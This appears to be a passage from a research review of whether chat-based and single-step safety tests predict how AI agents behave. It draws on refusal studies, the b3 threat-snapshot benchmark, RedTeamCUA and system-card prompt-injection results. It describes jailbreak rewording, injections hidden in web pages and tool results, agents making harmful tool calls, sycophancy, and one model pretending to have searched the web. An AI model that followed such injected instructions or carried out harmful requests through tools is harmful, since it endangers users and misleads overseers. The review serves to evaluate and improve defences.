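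*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) offers a somewhat larger comparison, of eight open models. The same calculation for these models gives 0.24, which is still weak. In chat, seven of the eight refused between 89% and nearly 100% of harmful requests, so small differences decided the chat ranking. With tools and an instruction to use them, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 79%. A chat test can't separate the models when almost all of them score well on it, even if their tendencies to refuse in chat and with tools are related.

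The share of requests that a model didn't refuse in chat also didn't match its rate of unsafe calls. The share was lower than the rate for Llama and Qwen and higher for the other three models. For Qwen, the share was 25% and the rate was 54%, while for Command R they were 33% and 11%. Chat tests can therefore make an agent look less safe than it is, although Gupta and colleagues conclude that they overestimate safety.

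The chat test does best on individual cases. In all five models, requests refused in chat led to unsafe calls less often than requests that weren't refused. For Llama the rate was about half as high, but for Qwen it was 52% compared with 62%, a difference that is of little use to an engineer deciding where to put a guard.

### The refusal signal inside the models

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. A model represents a request as long lists of numbers as it processes the text. The researchers averaged these numbers over harmful requests and subtracted the average for benign ones, which gave a "refusal direction" for each model. The further a request's numbers lie along this direction, the stronger the refusal signal. The researchers measured this signal just before the model began its response.

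The signal was weaker with tools present than in chat in four of the five models, all but Llama. In all five, a weak signal predicted an unsafe call. In a random pair of one unsafe run and one safe run, the unsafe run has the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

Restoring the weakened signal to its chat level reversed 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen, 34% in Command R and 90% in Gemma, which suggests that the weaker signal isn't the whole cause. In most of the reversals, the model made no call at all. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% remained unsafe. The researchers then strengthened the signal further, but found no setting that removed nearly all unsafe calls without suppressing ordinary tool use or garbling the output. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than which action it chooses.

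Rodríguez and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method. When tools were present, they could still read from a model's internal numbers whether a request was harmful, usually only a little less accurately than in chat. But the level of harmfulness at which the model refused changed. The difference was greatest for requests that the models represented as less harmful, which they mostly refused in chat and often carried out with tools. Refusals were also easier to overcome with tools. Among requests that a model refused in both settings, an automated attack succeeded more often with tools in all seven models attacked. For Llama-3.1-70B, it overcame every refusal with tools and none in chat. Equal refusal rates in the two settings therefore don't show that the refusals are equally hard to overcome.

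Training a model to refuse in plain text can still make it refuse harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on 80 plain-text refusals and 80 harmless examples, none of which included tool calls. In three models, the training reduced harmful calls by 20, 55 and 62 points, and the models still used the tool for at least 95% of benign requests. In the other four, ordinary tool use declined, so it is unclear whether they had learned to refuse or had only become worse at calling tools. Each model was trained only once, so the experiment doesn't show how often refusals transfer.

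### Other explanations for the gap

Gupta and colleagues changed more than the availability of tools. Their chat prompts don't mention tools, while the matching agent prompts name a specific one, and a model might respond to this difference in wording. Rodríguez and colleagues avoided most of this problem by leaving the user's request unchanged and varying only the instructions around it. Telling the model that it was an agent had little effect. Showing it the relevant tools, while still asking for a reply in prose, lowered refusals in all eight models, by 9 to 55 points. Telling it to make the call instead brought the total drop to 16 to 84 points. The wording of the request therefore can't explain the whole gap. The size of the gap is still somewhat uncertain, because the researchers used a language model to identify refusals in chat but checked the tool calls to identify compliance with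 tools.

This seems to conflict with BrowserART, where Kumar and colleagues also gave models dummy tools without the rest of the browser agent and found that they refused about as reliably as in chat. One possible reason is that Rodríguez and colleagues always included the functions that the harmful task required. The two studies also tested different models. Kumar and colleagues suspected that developers had already trained theirs to refuse harmful tool calls, but not to refuse as full browser agents with long records of pages and past actions. If so, the gap appears in settings that safety training didn't cover, and we can infer little about one kind of agent from the size of the gap in another. For models that process images as well as text, *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a much smaller average increase in failures to refuse, 5.7 points. Claude Opus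 4.6 had the lowest failure rate without tools, 13.6%, which rose to 18.1% with them.

Most of these experiments use simulated tools. In the GAP benchmark, the tools return all their data whatever the query, and they don't check logins or permissions. Their descriptions state that they give access to sensitive data, so in four of the six fields any call to a data tool counts as forbidden. This could penalise an agent that was only checking whether a record existed. The legitimate scenarios give some idea of how often the rules are too strict. The rules flagged 3.8% of those runs, and 14.2% for DeepSeek, which is too few to explain the main results. The corresponding figures in *Behavior Beyond Text* are 1.4% to 3.4%.

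Bonás and colleagues replayed such calls in a simulated company with files and staff records to test whether they would have any effect. Of the calls that accompanied a refusal or an objection, 69% changed something in the simulation. A real company might have stopped many of them, but few tests can show how many. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), only 5 of 40 agent safety benchmarks use live systems or containers, which reproduce a working computer environment. The experiments in this section therefore come closer to measuring how often agents attempt an action than how often the action takes effect.

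The agents are also simpler than most products. Gupta and colleagues' agents have no memory or planning software, and the researchers recorded the tool calls without executing them. A more complete agent could do more harm, as the browser agents did, but it could also fail to complete a harmful task for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), an agent called DrugAgent gave harmful results in 1.3% of cases but explicitly refused only 8.7% of the requests, so most of its harmless outcomes didn't come from a refusal that the test could recognise.

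A model may also have a low rate of unsafe calls only because it seldom uses tools. Command R ranks as the safest of the five models when they have tools, but it made a call on just 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Without Command R, the rank correlation is 0 instead of −0.1, so the weak agreement doesn't depend on that model. In the GAP benchmark, Claude made no tool call in 74% of harmful runs with the neutral prompt. Its share of safe runs is 80% overall but 24% among runs with at least one call, where the six models range from 11% to 24%.

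That adjustment overcorrects. When a request is harmful and nearly every tool leads to protected data, making no tool call is usually the right response. Excluding runs without a call therefore removes most of a cautious model's successes and keeps its failures. Yet a model can still give a harmful answer without using a tool. In the tests by Nawal and colleagues, Mistral-7B fetched the web page for only 8% of harmful requests, but in 60% of all cases it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge without fetching anything.

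A better check is whether the same model uses the same tools properly when the request is legitimate. In Lumen-bench, Bonás and colleagues paired 11 of their harmful requests with benign tasks that need the same operations. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 benign trials and carried out none of the paired harmful requests, so an inability to use the tools doesn't explain its caution. In the full set of 6,480 cases per model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no substantive tool calls. For such models, refusal in chat and safe conduct with tools may well go together when the request is openly unethical. Lumen-bench contains no hidden instructions or jailbreaks, and each case is a single session without memory, so its results don't show what the same models do when the harm is harder to recognise or develops over a longer run.

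## Testing the model at single moments of an agent's run

A chat test leaves out the documents, tool results and earlier steps that a model receives inside an agent. A test of the whole agent includes them, but it takes more work to build and makes it harder to tell which part failed. A third kind of test runs the model alone on the exact input it would receive at one moment of an agent's run. For the invoice agent, that could be the moment after it has read the invoice and before it proposes a payment.

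Testers can test a language model at a single moment of an agent's run because the model keeps nothing between calls. The surrounding software sends it the whole record each time, including the developer's instructions, the conversation, the tool definitions and the tool results. A tester who has that record can replay the same moment with any model.

### Threat snapshots in the b3 benchmark

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) call such a moment a threat snapshot in *Breaking Agent Backbones*. The team, mainly from the security company Lakera and the UK AI Security Institute, presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. A snapshot describes the agent's purpose, the point it has reached and its complete context before any attack. It also specifies the attacker's aim and route, where the attack text enters the context, and a rule that scores the model's output from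 0 to 1. In one snapshot, a travel planner has just read several web pages, one of which contains text meant to get a phishing link into the itinerary. In another, a legal assistant might email protected witness information to an outsider.

The b3 benchmark contains ten applications, each in three versions. The first version has minimal safety instructions. The second has stricter instructions and, where relevant, more ordinary text in the context. The third adds a judge to the first version, and the tested model serves as that judge.

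Generic attacks rarely fit a particular application, so the team collected new ones through a game in which 947 players each tried to break the applications while playing against one of seven models. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, and 10,935 scored above 75 out of 100. The team replayed those 10,935 on all seven models and kept the seven attacks with the highest average score for each version of each application, for a total of 210, or about 0.1% of all the attacks collected. These 210 score 0.56 on average across models, compared with 0.18 for the weaker attacks that the team published. b3 therefore measures how a model performs under strong attack rather than in ordinary use.

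Fixed rules score each response, because players might have attacked a judge model instead of the application. The rules measure, for example, how much of a confidential text the model reveals, or how closely a tool call matches the one the attacker wanted. Each model faces all 21 attacks on each of the ten applications in all three versions, five times each, for a total of 3,150 responses. Its vulnerability score is the average of the response scores, so 0.5 can mean that half the attacks succeeded completely or that all of them succeeded halfway.

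Across 34 models, turning on reasoning generally lowered the vulnerability score. The exceptions were two very small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano. Model size made no meaningful difference without reasoning and only a modest one with it, and a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, came first. Closed models did better than open ones, but b3 tested them with their providers' own guards switched on, whereas it tested the open models alone.

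Claude Haiku 4.5 also came first in each of the three versions, so the choice of defence had little effect on which model to choose. The kind of task mattered more. When the team built ten new snapshots and adapted the attacks to them, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the original. About 3% of random rankings would agree at least that well, according to the paper. If the check had covered all 34 models, such agreement would almost never arise by chance, so it probably covered only a few of them.

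### From one step to the whole run

Bazinska and colleagues argue that a model that is weak at a single step will also be weak over several, which gives "a lower bound on system security". This is plausible for the model itself, but it doesn't follow for the whole agent system, where a guard or a missing permission can stop what a weak model attempts. A good score doesn't guarantee safety either, because an attack may work at a moment that nobody tested.

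For attacks that need several steps, they propose one snapshot per step and take the lowest vulnerability score in the chain as a lower bound on the overall risk. Suppose an attack must first corrupt a research agent's report and then use the report to mislead a trading agent. If q₁ is the chance that the first step works, and q₂ the chance that the second works once the first has, then

P(both steps work) = q₁ × q₂ ≤ min(q₁, q₂)

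If both chances are 50%, the attack succeeds 25% of the time, but the minimum of the two is 50%. For this one route, the minimum is an upper bound. Bazinska and colleagues call it a lower bound because other routes may also succeed, but it is a lower bound only if those routes add at least as much risk as the minimum overstates for this one.

The paper doesn't test its results against full agents. It compares its methods and types of attack with those of four agent benchmarks, but not whether the same models do well on both. It leaves the study of how an attack spreads beyond one step to future work.

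*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a check. It tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, with prompt injections placed in web pages. Some runs began on the page with the injection and others at the start of the user's task. Starting on the page with the injection assumes, as a snapshot does, that the attack has already reached the model, but these runs aren't strictly snapshots because the agent continues to act.

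On the same 50 tasks, starting at the beginning rather than at the injection reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 50% for an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, the rate fell from 46% to 10% with supervision, and from 94% to 42% when a simulated inattentive user approved everything. The ranking stayed the same, but there were only three configurations, and two of them were Operator. No single correction fits all three rates. Halving the rate measured from the injection gives the right rate for Claude and nearly the right one for Operator with the inattentive user, but it gives 23% for the supervised Operator, more than twice the actual rate. Liao and colleagues had also picked these tasks for their high success rates in earlier tests that began at the injection, so part of the fall may be because some of the earlier attacks succeeded by luck.

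Much of the protection in the full runs came from the agents' incompetence. The Claude 3.7 agent failed to reach the injection in 15 of 50 runs. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to reach it in only 2, and attacks on it succeeded in 38 of 46 runs (83%). Claude Opus 4.6 reached it in every run, recognised the attack in 25 of 50 and fell for it in the other 25. A correction based on the Claude 3.7 agent would have badly underestimated the risk for Opus 4.5. Tests that started at the injection gave a better warning of what a more capable agent would do.

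### Standalone attacks and attacks on recorded calls

Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how much an agent's context changes the model's response by comparing attacks on a model alone with attacks on the same model in that context. They published two papers on this, both called *Mind the Gap* and unrelated to the GAP benchmark. The first covers GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and the second adds Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their tool, AgentSeer, divides a recorded run into individual model calls. They recorded a system of six cooperating agents that analysed a shop's sales, and the run contained 29 calls with GPT-OSS and 27 with Gemini.

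The papers' "agent-level" attacks each target one of these recorded calls. They therefore also test single moments, with no live agent continuing the run afterwards. A judge model rated how harmful each output was, and only the maximum rating counted as a success.

The standalone test started with 50 harmful requests and removed those that the model didn't refuse when asked plainly. A second model then reworded each remaining request for up to four rounds, which overcame 15 of 38 refusals by GPT-OSS (39.47%) and 22 of 44 by Gemini (50.00%). These percentages leave out the requests that each model didn't refuse at the start, 12 for GPT-OSS and 6 for Gemini. If those also count as failures, the two models are nearly tied, with GPT-OSS failing on 27 of the original 50 requests and Gemini on 28.

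Wicaksono and colleagues then inserted the successful prompts into the recorded calls. The prompts worked 57% of the time on GPT-OSS and 28% on Gemini when presented as user messages, and 40% and 0% when presented as tool outputs. By these figures Gemini is the safer model inside the agent, but a different way of delivering the prompts as user messages reversed the order again, with success rates of 40% on GPT-OSS and 53% on Gemini.

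These percentages cover only prompts that had already worked once, so they aren't comparable with the standalone rates. The 57% is a drop from 100%, not a rise from 39%. The agent's context may not have caused even that drop. When the researchers found new attacks on GPT-OSS inside the recorded calls and replayed them in the same context, the attacks lost 50% to 80% of their effect. The prompts from the standalone test may be just as unstable, but the researchers didn't replay them on the standalone model.

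The same gap in the design affects the most striking result, the failures that Wicaksono and colleagues found only in the agent's context. For GPT-OSS, they took 15 of the 23 requests on which the standalone attack had failed and attacked them again at each recorded call, for up to five rounds. On average, 46% of attacks succeeded at calls that involved tools and 37% at the others, compared with 24% and 15% for Gemini. But the rates for GPT-OSS are close to the 39% success rate of the first standalone attack. If that attack failed on these requests largely by chance, a second standalone attack might have succeeded about as often. The difference between calls with and without tools is better evidence that context matters, since both figures come from the same procedure.

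The success rate of the transferred prompts also varied widely between recorded calls, from 13% to 87% for GPT-OSS and from 0% to 68% for Gemini. The result of a test at a single moment therefore depends heavily on which moment the tester picks. Averaging over many moments is better for estimating accidental exposure, but an attacker who can choose the moment will look for the most vulnerable one.

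### One scaffold, opposite effects on two models

The scaffold around a model can also change what a safety test measures. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran four safety benchmarks on six models, directly and through three scaffolds. The first let the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. The second had another copy of the model criticise its answer. The third, called map-reduce, had the model split a question into smaller ones, answer each in a separate call and combine the answers. Gringras preregistered the main hypotheses and analysed 60,112 scored answers.

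On average, the first two scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. The effect varied widely between models, especially for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The table shows the share of answers in which the model did not give in to the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct | Reasoning and tools | Critic | Map-reduce |
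|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 34.2% |

Map-reduce made Opus much more sycophantic and Llama much less so, by 16.8 and 18.8 points, while the average barely moved. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the scaffold depends on the model. One can write any score in the table as

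score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

A fixed correction would add the scaffold effect, here +0.4 points, to every model's direct score. It would predict system scores of 49.4% for Opus and 11.4% for Llama, and miss by 17 and 18 points. A fixed multiplier doesn't work either, because the factor would have to be 0.66 for Opus and 2.7 for Llama. A straight line fitted afterwards to these five models does better, with a largest error of about 10 points. But it predicts between 30% and 37% for every model, although their direct scores range from 11% to 49%, so it makes little use of the model test. Measuring the interaction between a new model and the scaffold requires running them together, which is the test the correction was supposed to replace.

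Interactions don't always change a ranking. All five models kept their original order under the other two scaffolds. A buyer choosing by the direct test would have chosen correctly for those scaffolds but not for map-reduce, where Opus fell from first to third.

Gringras found a possible cause in the smaller questions that the models wrote for themselves. Those written by Opus mentioned the user's views, values or political leaning in 50% of items, and those written by Llama did so in 26%. When Opus included such details, it resisted the user's opinion in 19% of items, compared with 46% otherwise. This association comes from an exploratory analysis and doesn't prove that the details caused the change. If they did, a snapshot that gives every model the same text would miss the effect, because each model writes part of its own input during a run.

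Some of the harm attributed to map-reduce comes from the test. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce's separate calls usually left out the answer options. On a sample of bias and truthfulness questions, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama. Gringras's earlier account on LessWrong, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, included sycophancy results for Gemini, which the paper omits because they came from a different Gemini model. Both report the same sycophancy results for Opus and Llama, which moved in opposite directions. All these results concern answers to questions, though, and an agent that flatters its user in text won't necessarily take forbidden actions.

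### Forecasts from real conversations

The strongest evidence that replayed moments can predict behaviour in use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real, de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then estimated how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur and compared the estimates with the rates after release.

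Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for a test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easier to reach when some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, though it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where rates did change.

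The worst forecast was of how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, a 21-fold error. To find the source of such errors, they also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test environment and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

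For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses. The imitation became hard to detect when the model had access to the original run, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. Another model asked to pick the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without that access. This test measured only realism, and a realistic simulation can still give a wrong forecast.

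OpenAI used its method under favourable conditions. The product stayed much the same, each model was similar to the one before, and the users were mostly ordinary people rather than attackers. The conversations also didn't look like tests. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of runs from conventional test sets. The b3 snapshots might also look like tests to a model, since one includes a request for an investment report on a company called PonziCorp.

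### What happens before and after the snapshot

A snapshot contains only the state that the tester put into it. If the invoice agent saves a wrong account number in March, a snapshot of its April payment can show whether the agent uses the saved number, but not how often it saves wrong numbers. One of b3's applications has the same limit, since it begins with an attack already stored in the agent's memory.

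The earlier steps in a snapshot usually come from the tester or another model, so the tested model never has to deal with its own mistakes. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments with chat, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. But agents have more opportunity to go wrong, because one run can involve hundreds of tool calls. If each of 100 calls had an independent 1% chance of a new mistake, 63% of runs would contain at least one. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because a model that has misread an invoice will base its next steps on the misreading.

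Guards also act during a run. In the full tests by Liao and colleagues, Operator's safety checks stopped 30 of the 50 attacks and its requests for permission stopped 3 more. A snapshot ends with the model's output, before a guard outside the model has responded, so it can't show whether a blocked agent would give up, ask the user or try another way.

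## One model in several products, with safeguards on and off

To find out what safeguards add, testers have to run the same attacks with and without them. Anthropic does this for prompt injection in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. It also repeats the tests in several kinds of product, so readers can compare the same model's results across them.

The cards call these surroundings surfaces. In coding, the agent works with files and commands. In computer use, it operates programs through their graphical interface, and in browser use, it works on web pages. In each scenario, the agent gets an ordinary task, and the content it reads contains an attack. The attacker gets 200 tries per scenario in most of these tests, and 10 in the browser. Anthropic reports the share of all tries that succeed and the number of scenarios in which at least one try succeeds. Every try includes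 an attack, so neither figure predicts how often ordinary users come to harm.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes two layers outside the model that protect the agent. Probes flag suspicious tool results before the model acts on them, like the input classifier in the invoice example, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls, like the judge. Auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, combines the two. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently, but layers that act at different points can still miss the same attacks.

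### The effect of the surface

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, contains the best-known figures. In coding, no attack succeeded, even with safeguards off and 200 tries per scenario. When the model used a graphical interface and reasoned at length before acting, 17.8% of single tries succeeded without safeguards, and attackers succeeded within 200 tries in 78.6% of scenarios. Safeguards lowered these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%.

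The two tests used different attackers, although VentureBeat described this as moving the same attack from one surface to another. Both attackers were versions of Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. The earlier version for graphical interfaces had stopped working on the previous model, Opus 4.5, with extended reasoning, so Anthropic had asked Gray Swan for a stronger one. Against the earlier version, Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also scored 0% in the graphical interface. The jump from 0% to 17.8% therefore can't be attributed to the surface alone.

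The figures for 200 tries also rest on few scenarios. Later cards give the number as 14, which fits the February percentages. The attacker broke 11 scenarios without safeguards and 8 with them. If every try had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would almost certainly have broken all 14 within 50 tries, but three withstood 200 tries even without safeguards. Success depended heavily on the scenario, so an average over scenarios is a poor guide to any one of them.

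Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 allows a better comparison because it covers four models on three surfaces. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with extended reasoning on. The first three columns of figures show results without safeguards.

| Model | Coding | Graphical interface | Browser | Browser with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 0% |
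| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 0.08% |

The attacks still differ between columns. Shade produced the coding and graphical interface attacks, and professional red-teamers produced the browser attacks. But the models' order also changes, so the combination of surface and attacker doesn't just make the test harder or easier for all of them. Mythos 5 looks slightly safer than Opus 5 in coding, but in the browser it does about as badly as Opus 4.8. Its browser rate is 66 times its coding rate, compared with 3 times for Sonnet 5. This is another interaction of the kind that Gringras found with scaffolds, and no fixed correction could turn a coding score into a browser score. The only stable result is that Opus 4.8 comes last on every surface.

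How often a model refuses harmful requests from users also varies by product. In the tests Anthropic reported in September, Opus 5 refused 83.6% of malicious requests in Claude Code, while the three other models refused about 90%. In computer use, it refused 93.75%, while the others refused about 85%. The two tests used different requests, so their subject matter may explain part of the change in ranking.

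A model that resists injection does not necessarily refuse malicious requests either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, and Anthropic warned that it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

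### Zero successful attacks in the browser

With auto mode on, successful browser attacks against Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% of attempts to one success in 1,290 attempts, and those against the three newer models fell to zero. The zero for Opus 5 is a result for the whole agent system, although The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* credited it to the model. Without the safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios, and Opus 4.8, a far weaker model in this test, did almost as well as Opus 5 once auto mode was on. For a different browser agent built on Opus 5 without these safeguards, the starting point would be the model's own attack success rate of 3.70% of attempts.

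Attacks may also succeed occasionally even if none did in the test. When none of n independent trials succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. For 129 scenarios that is 2.3%, and this limit applies only to scenarios and attacks like those tested. The Decoder itself noted that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

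The browser table has no column for probes without auto mode, a setup that people use. Anthropic ran these tests in Claude Cowork, its product for office work, which always has the probes on, so no user has the setup in the "without safeguards" column. The auto mode column shows the best-protected setup. For Opus 4.8, the rate with probes alone is somewhere between 0.08% and 31.5%. The results also can't show how much of the protection came from the probes and how much from the classifier.

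Safeguards also change, and new ones don't always reduce the number of successful attacks. In February, Anthropic compared its previous browser safeguards with new ones. When Opus 4.6 ran without extended reasoning, attackers succeeded in 1 of 389 scenarios with the old safeguards and 3 with the new. This difference could easily be chance, and the new safeguards raised 15 times fewer false alarms in actual use.

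### How much gets past the probes

For coding, the July card gives results with the probes alone, so one can calculate what they let through:

surviving share = success rate with probes on ÷ success rate with probes off

| Model | Probes off | Probes on | Surviving share | Scenarios broken, off and on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 30% | 23 and 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 32% | 13 and 4 of 40 |
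| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 29% | 7 and 5 of 40 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 91% | 8 and 11 of 40 |

For three of the four models, the probes remove about 70% of the successes. Opus 4.8 fails about 12 times as often as Opus 5 with or without probes, so someone choosing between those two could have relied on the test of the bare model. But Mythos 5 fails slightly less often than Opus 5 without probes and more than twice as often with them.

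That reversal is suggestive, but a buyer shouldn't rely on it. With 8,000 tries per model, Mythos 5's rates amount to about 36 successes without probes and 33 with them. If the probes had let through 30% of the successes, as they did for the other models, only about 11 would have remained. Chance would almost never produce such a difference if the tries were independent. But tries in the same scenario share a task and tend to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to count scenarios. With probes on, the attacker broke 4 scenarios for Opus 5 and 11 for Mythos 5. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, two equally robust systems would differ at least that much about 8% of the time. The number of broken scenarios for Mythos 5 also rose from 8 to 11 when Anthropic switched the probes on. The probes probably didn't cause that rise, so it gives an idea of how much these counts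 vary from run to run.

Even when measured well, the surviving share depends on the model and the surface as well as the probes. Two models behind identical probes can have different shares if one responds to the warnings more often. In the graphical interface, 72% of the successful attacks against Opus 4.8 survived the probes, compared with 30% in coding. Using the coding figure in the chain rule for a computer-use agent would have understated the risk by more than half.

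Gray Swan trained the attacker on these 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. Training on the scenarios gave it an advantage over real attackers, who rarely know them in advance, but it couldn't adapt to the new models. Low rates such as 0.56% therefore also call for caution, because they may partly reflect attacks developed against earlier models.

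### Fable and Mythos, two systems on one model

Since June 2026, Anthropic has released its largest model under two names, Fable and Mythos, which have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has classifiers that block risky requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser classifiers and is for vetted organisations. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

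In June, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 against attacks on agents and applied the findings to Fable 5 "by extension", without separate results. That inference turned out to be wrong for prompt injection in coding. A reader could easily treat Fable and Mythos as one, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, calls both Mythos unless a difference matters.

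When a classifier in Fable flags a request, the software can have an older model answer instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Requests about cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. The September card was the first to include fallbacks in all the injection tests. In July, 0.45% of injection attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded in the coding tests. In September, 9.70% succeeded against Fable 5, which has the same weights, or about 22 times as many. The attacker appears to have been the same, since Sonnet 5, which has no fallback in this test, had nearly the same results in both cards.

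The reason is that Fable 5 hardly took part in its own test. Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests that received a valid response. For Fable 5.1 the figure was 95%. If f is the share of requests that the software passes on, then

system's success rate = f × rate for requests passed on + (1 − f) × rate for requests answered directly

For Fable 5.1 this gives 0.95 × 9.77% + 0.05 × 0% ≈ 9.3%, close to the measured 9.26%. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so a perfect model in its place would have changed the total very little. Comparing the totals for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is also of limited use here, because both mostly measure Opus 4.8.

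The same change affected Opus 5, which passed on 57% of its requests. Its rate in coding rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, although its weights were the same.

This is a case of compounding. When the cyber classifier flags possible misuse, it passes content that contains an attack to a model that is easier to mislead. Anthropic attributed almost the entire gap to this fallback and wrote that it was working on how its classifiers interact. The probes cut the rate for Fable 5.1 to 2.05%, but that is still several times the July rate for Mythos 5 without any probes.

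Ordinary programming rarely looks like these scenarios, so a fallback share of 95% probably exaggerates the effect in everyday use. In the browser test, Fable 5.1 handed 16% of the tries to other models, 11% to Opus 4.8 and 5% to Opus 5, which handles flagged requests about biology. But 21 of the 29 successful attacks came through these fallbacks, and 20 of those 21 were on Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded on about 17% of the tries that reached Opus 4.8 and 0.9% of those that Fable 5.1 handled itself. With auto mode on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and one succeeded on Fable 5 after a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

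The browser test can't show whether Fable 5 is less robust than Mythos 5 in the browser, because Anthropic changed the test environments between the two measurements. In July, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on a set of 129 environments. In September, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in 6.04% of attempts on a new set of 110. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 also scored better on the new set than on the old one.

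Anthropic found a milder version of the fallback problem in its alignment audit, in which automated testers look for many kinds of misconduct. Fable 5.1 with fallbacks scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models it fell back to answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Opus 5 had shown the same pattern. The older models' answers may be less useful to someone planning harm, since those models are less capable.

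The September card also corrects an error by Gray Swan, which had labelled some runs of the Claude 5 models "without thinking" although the models were reasoning in them. In the corrected graphical-interface test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with reasoning and 3.57% without. The mislabelling had hidden this difference in the July card, which showed almost none. The size of the effect is uncertain because the successful attacks without reasoning came from only 4 of 14 scenarios.

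### A stronger attacker

For the September card, Gray Swan also built a stronger version of its coding attacker by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic considers the test conditions far more favourable to the attacker than real-world conditions and reports the results as a stress test.

| System, with reasoning on | Probes off | Probes on | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
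| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |

Under the older attacker, Opus 5 was the second safest of these four systems without probes, at 2.68%. Here it is the least safe, at 90.93%. The earlier score measured how well old attacks carried over to a new system, and it did not predict what a better-trained attacker could do.

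The probes also affect the comparison more than in July. Without them, Sonnet 5 is by far the safest, 71 percentage points ahead of Opus 5. Adding them cuts that lead to 2.5 points and puts Fable 5.1 first. The small gaps among these three with probes on could change in another run. The drop in Sonnet 5's lead is much harder to attribute to chance, because the attacker broke at least 35 of the 40 scenarios for every system, so no single scenario dominates the averages.

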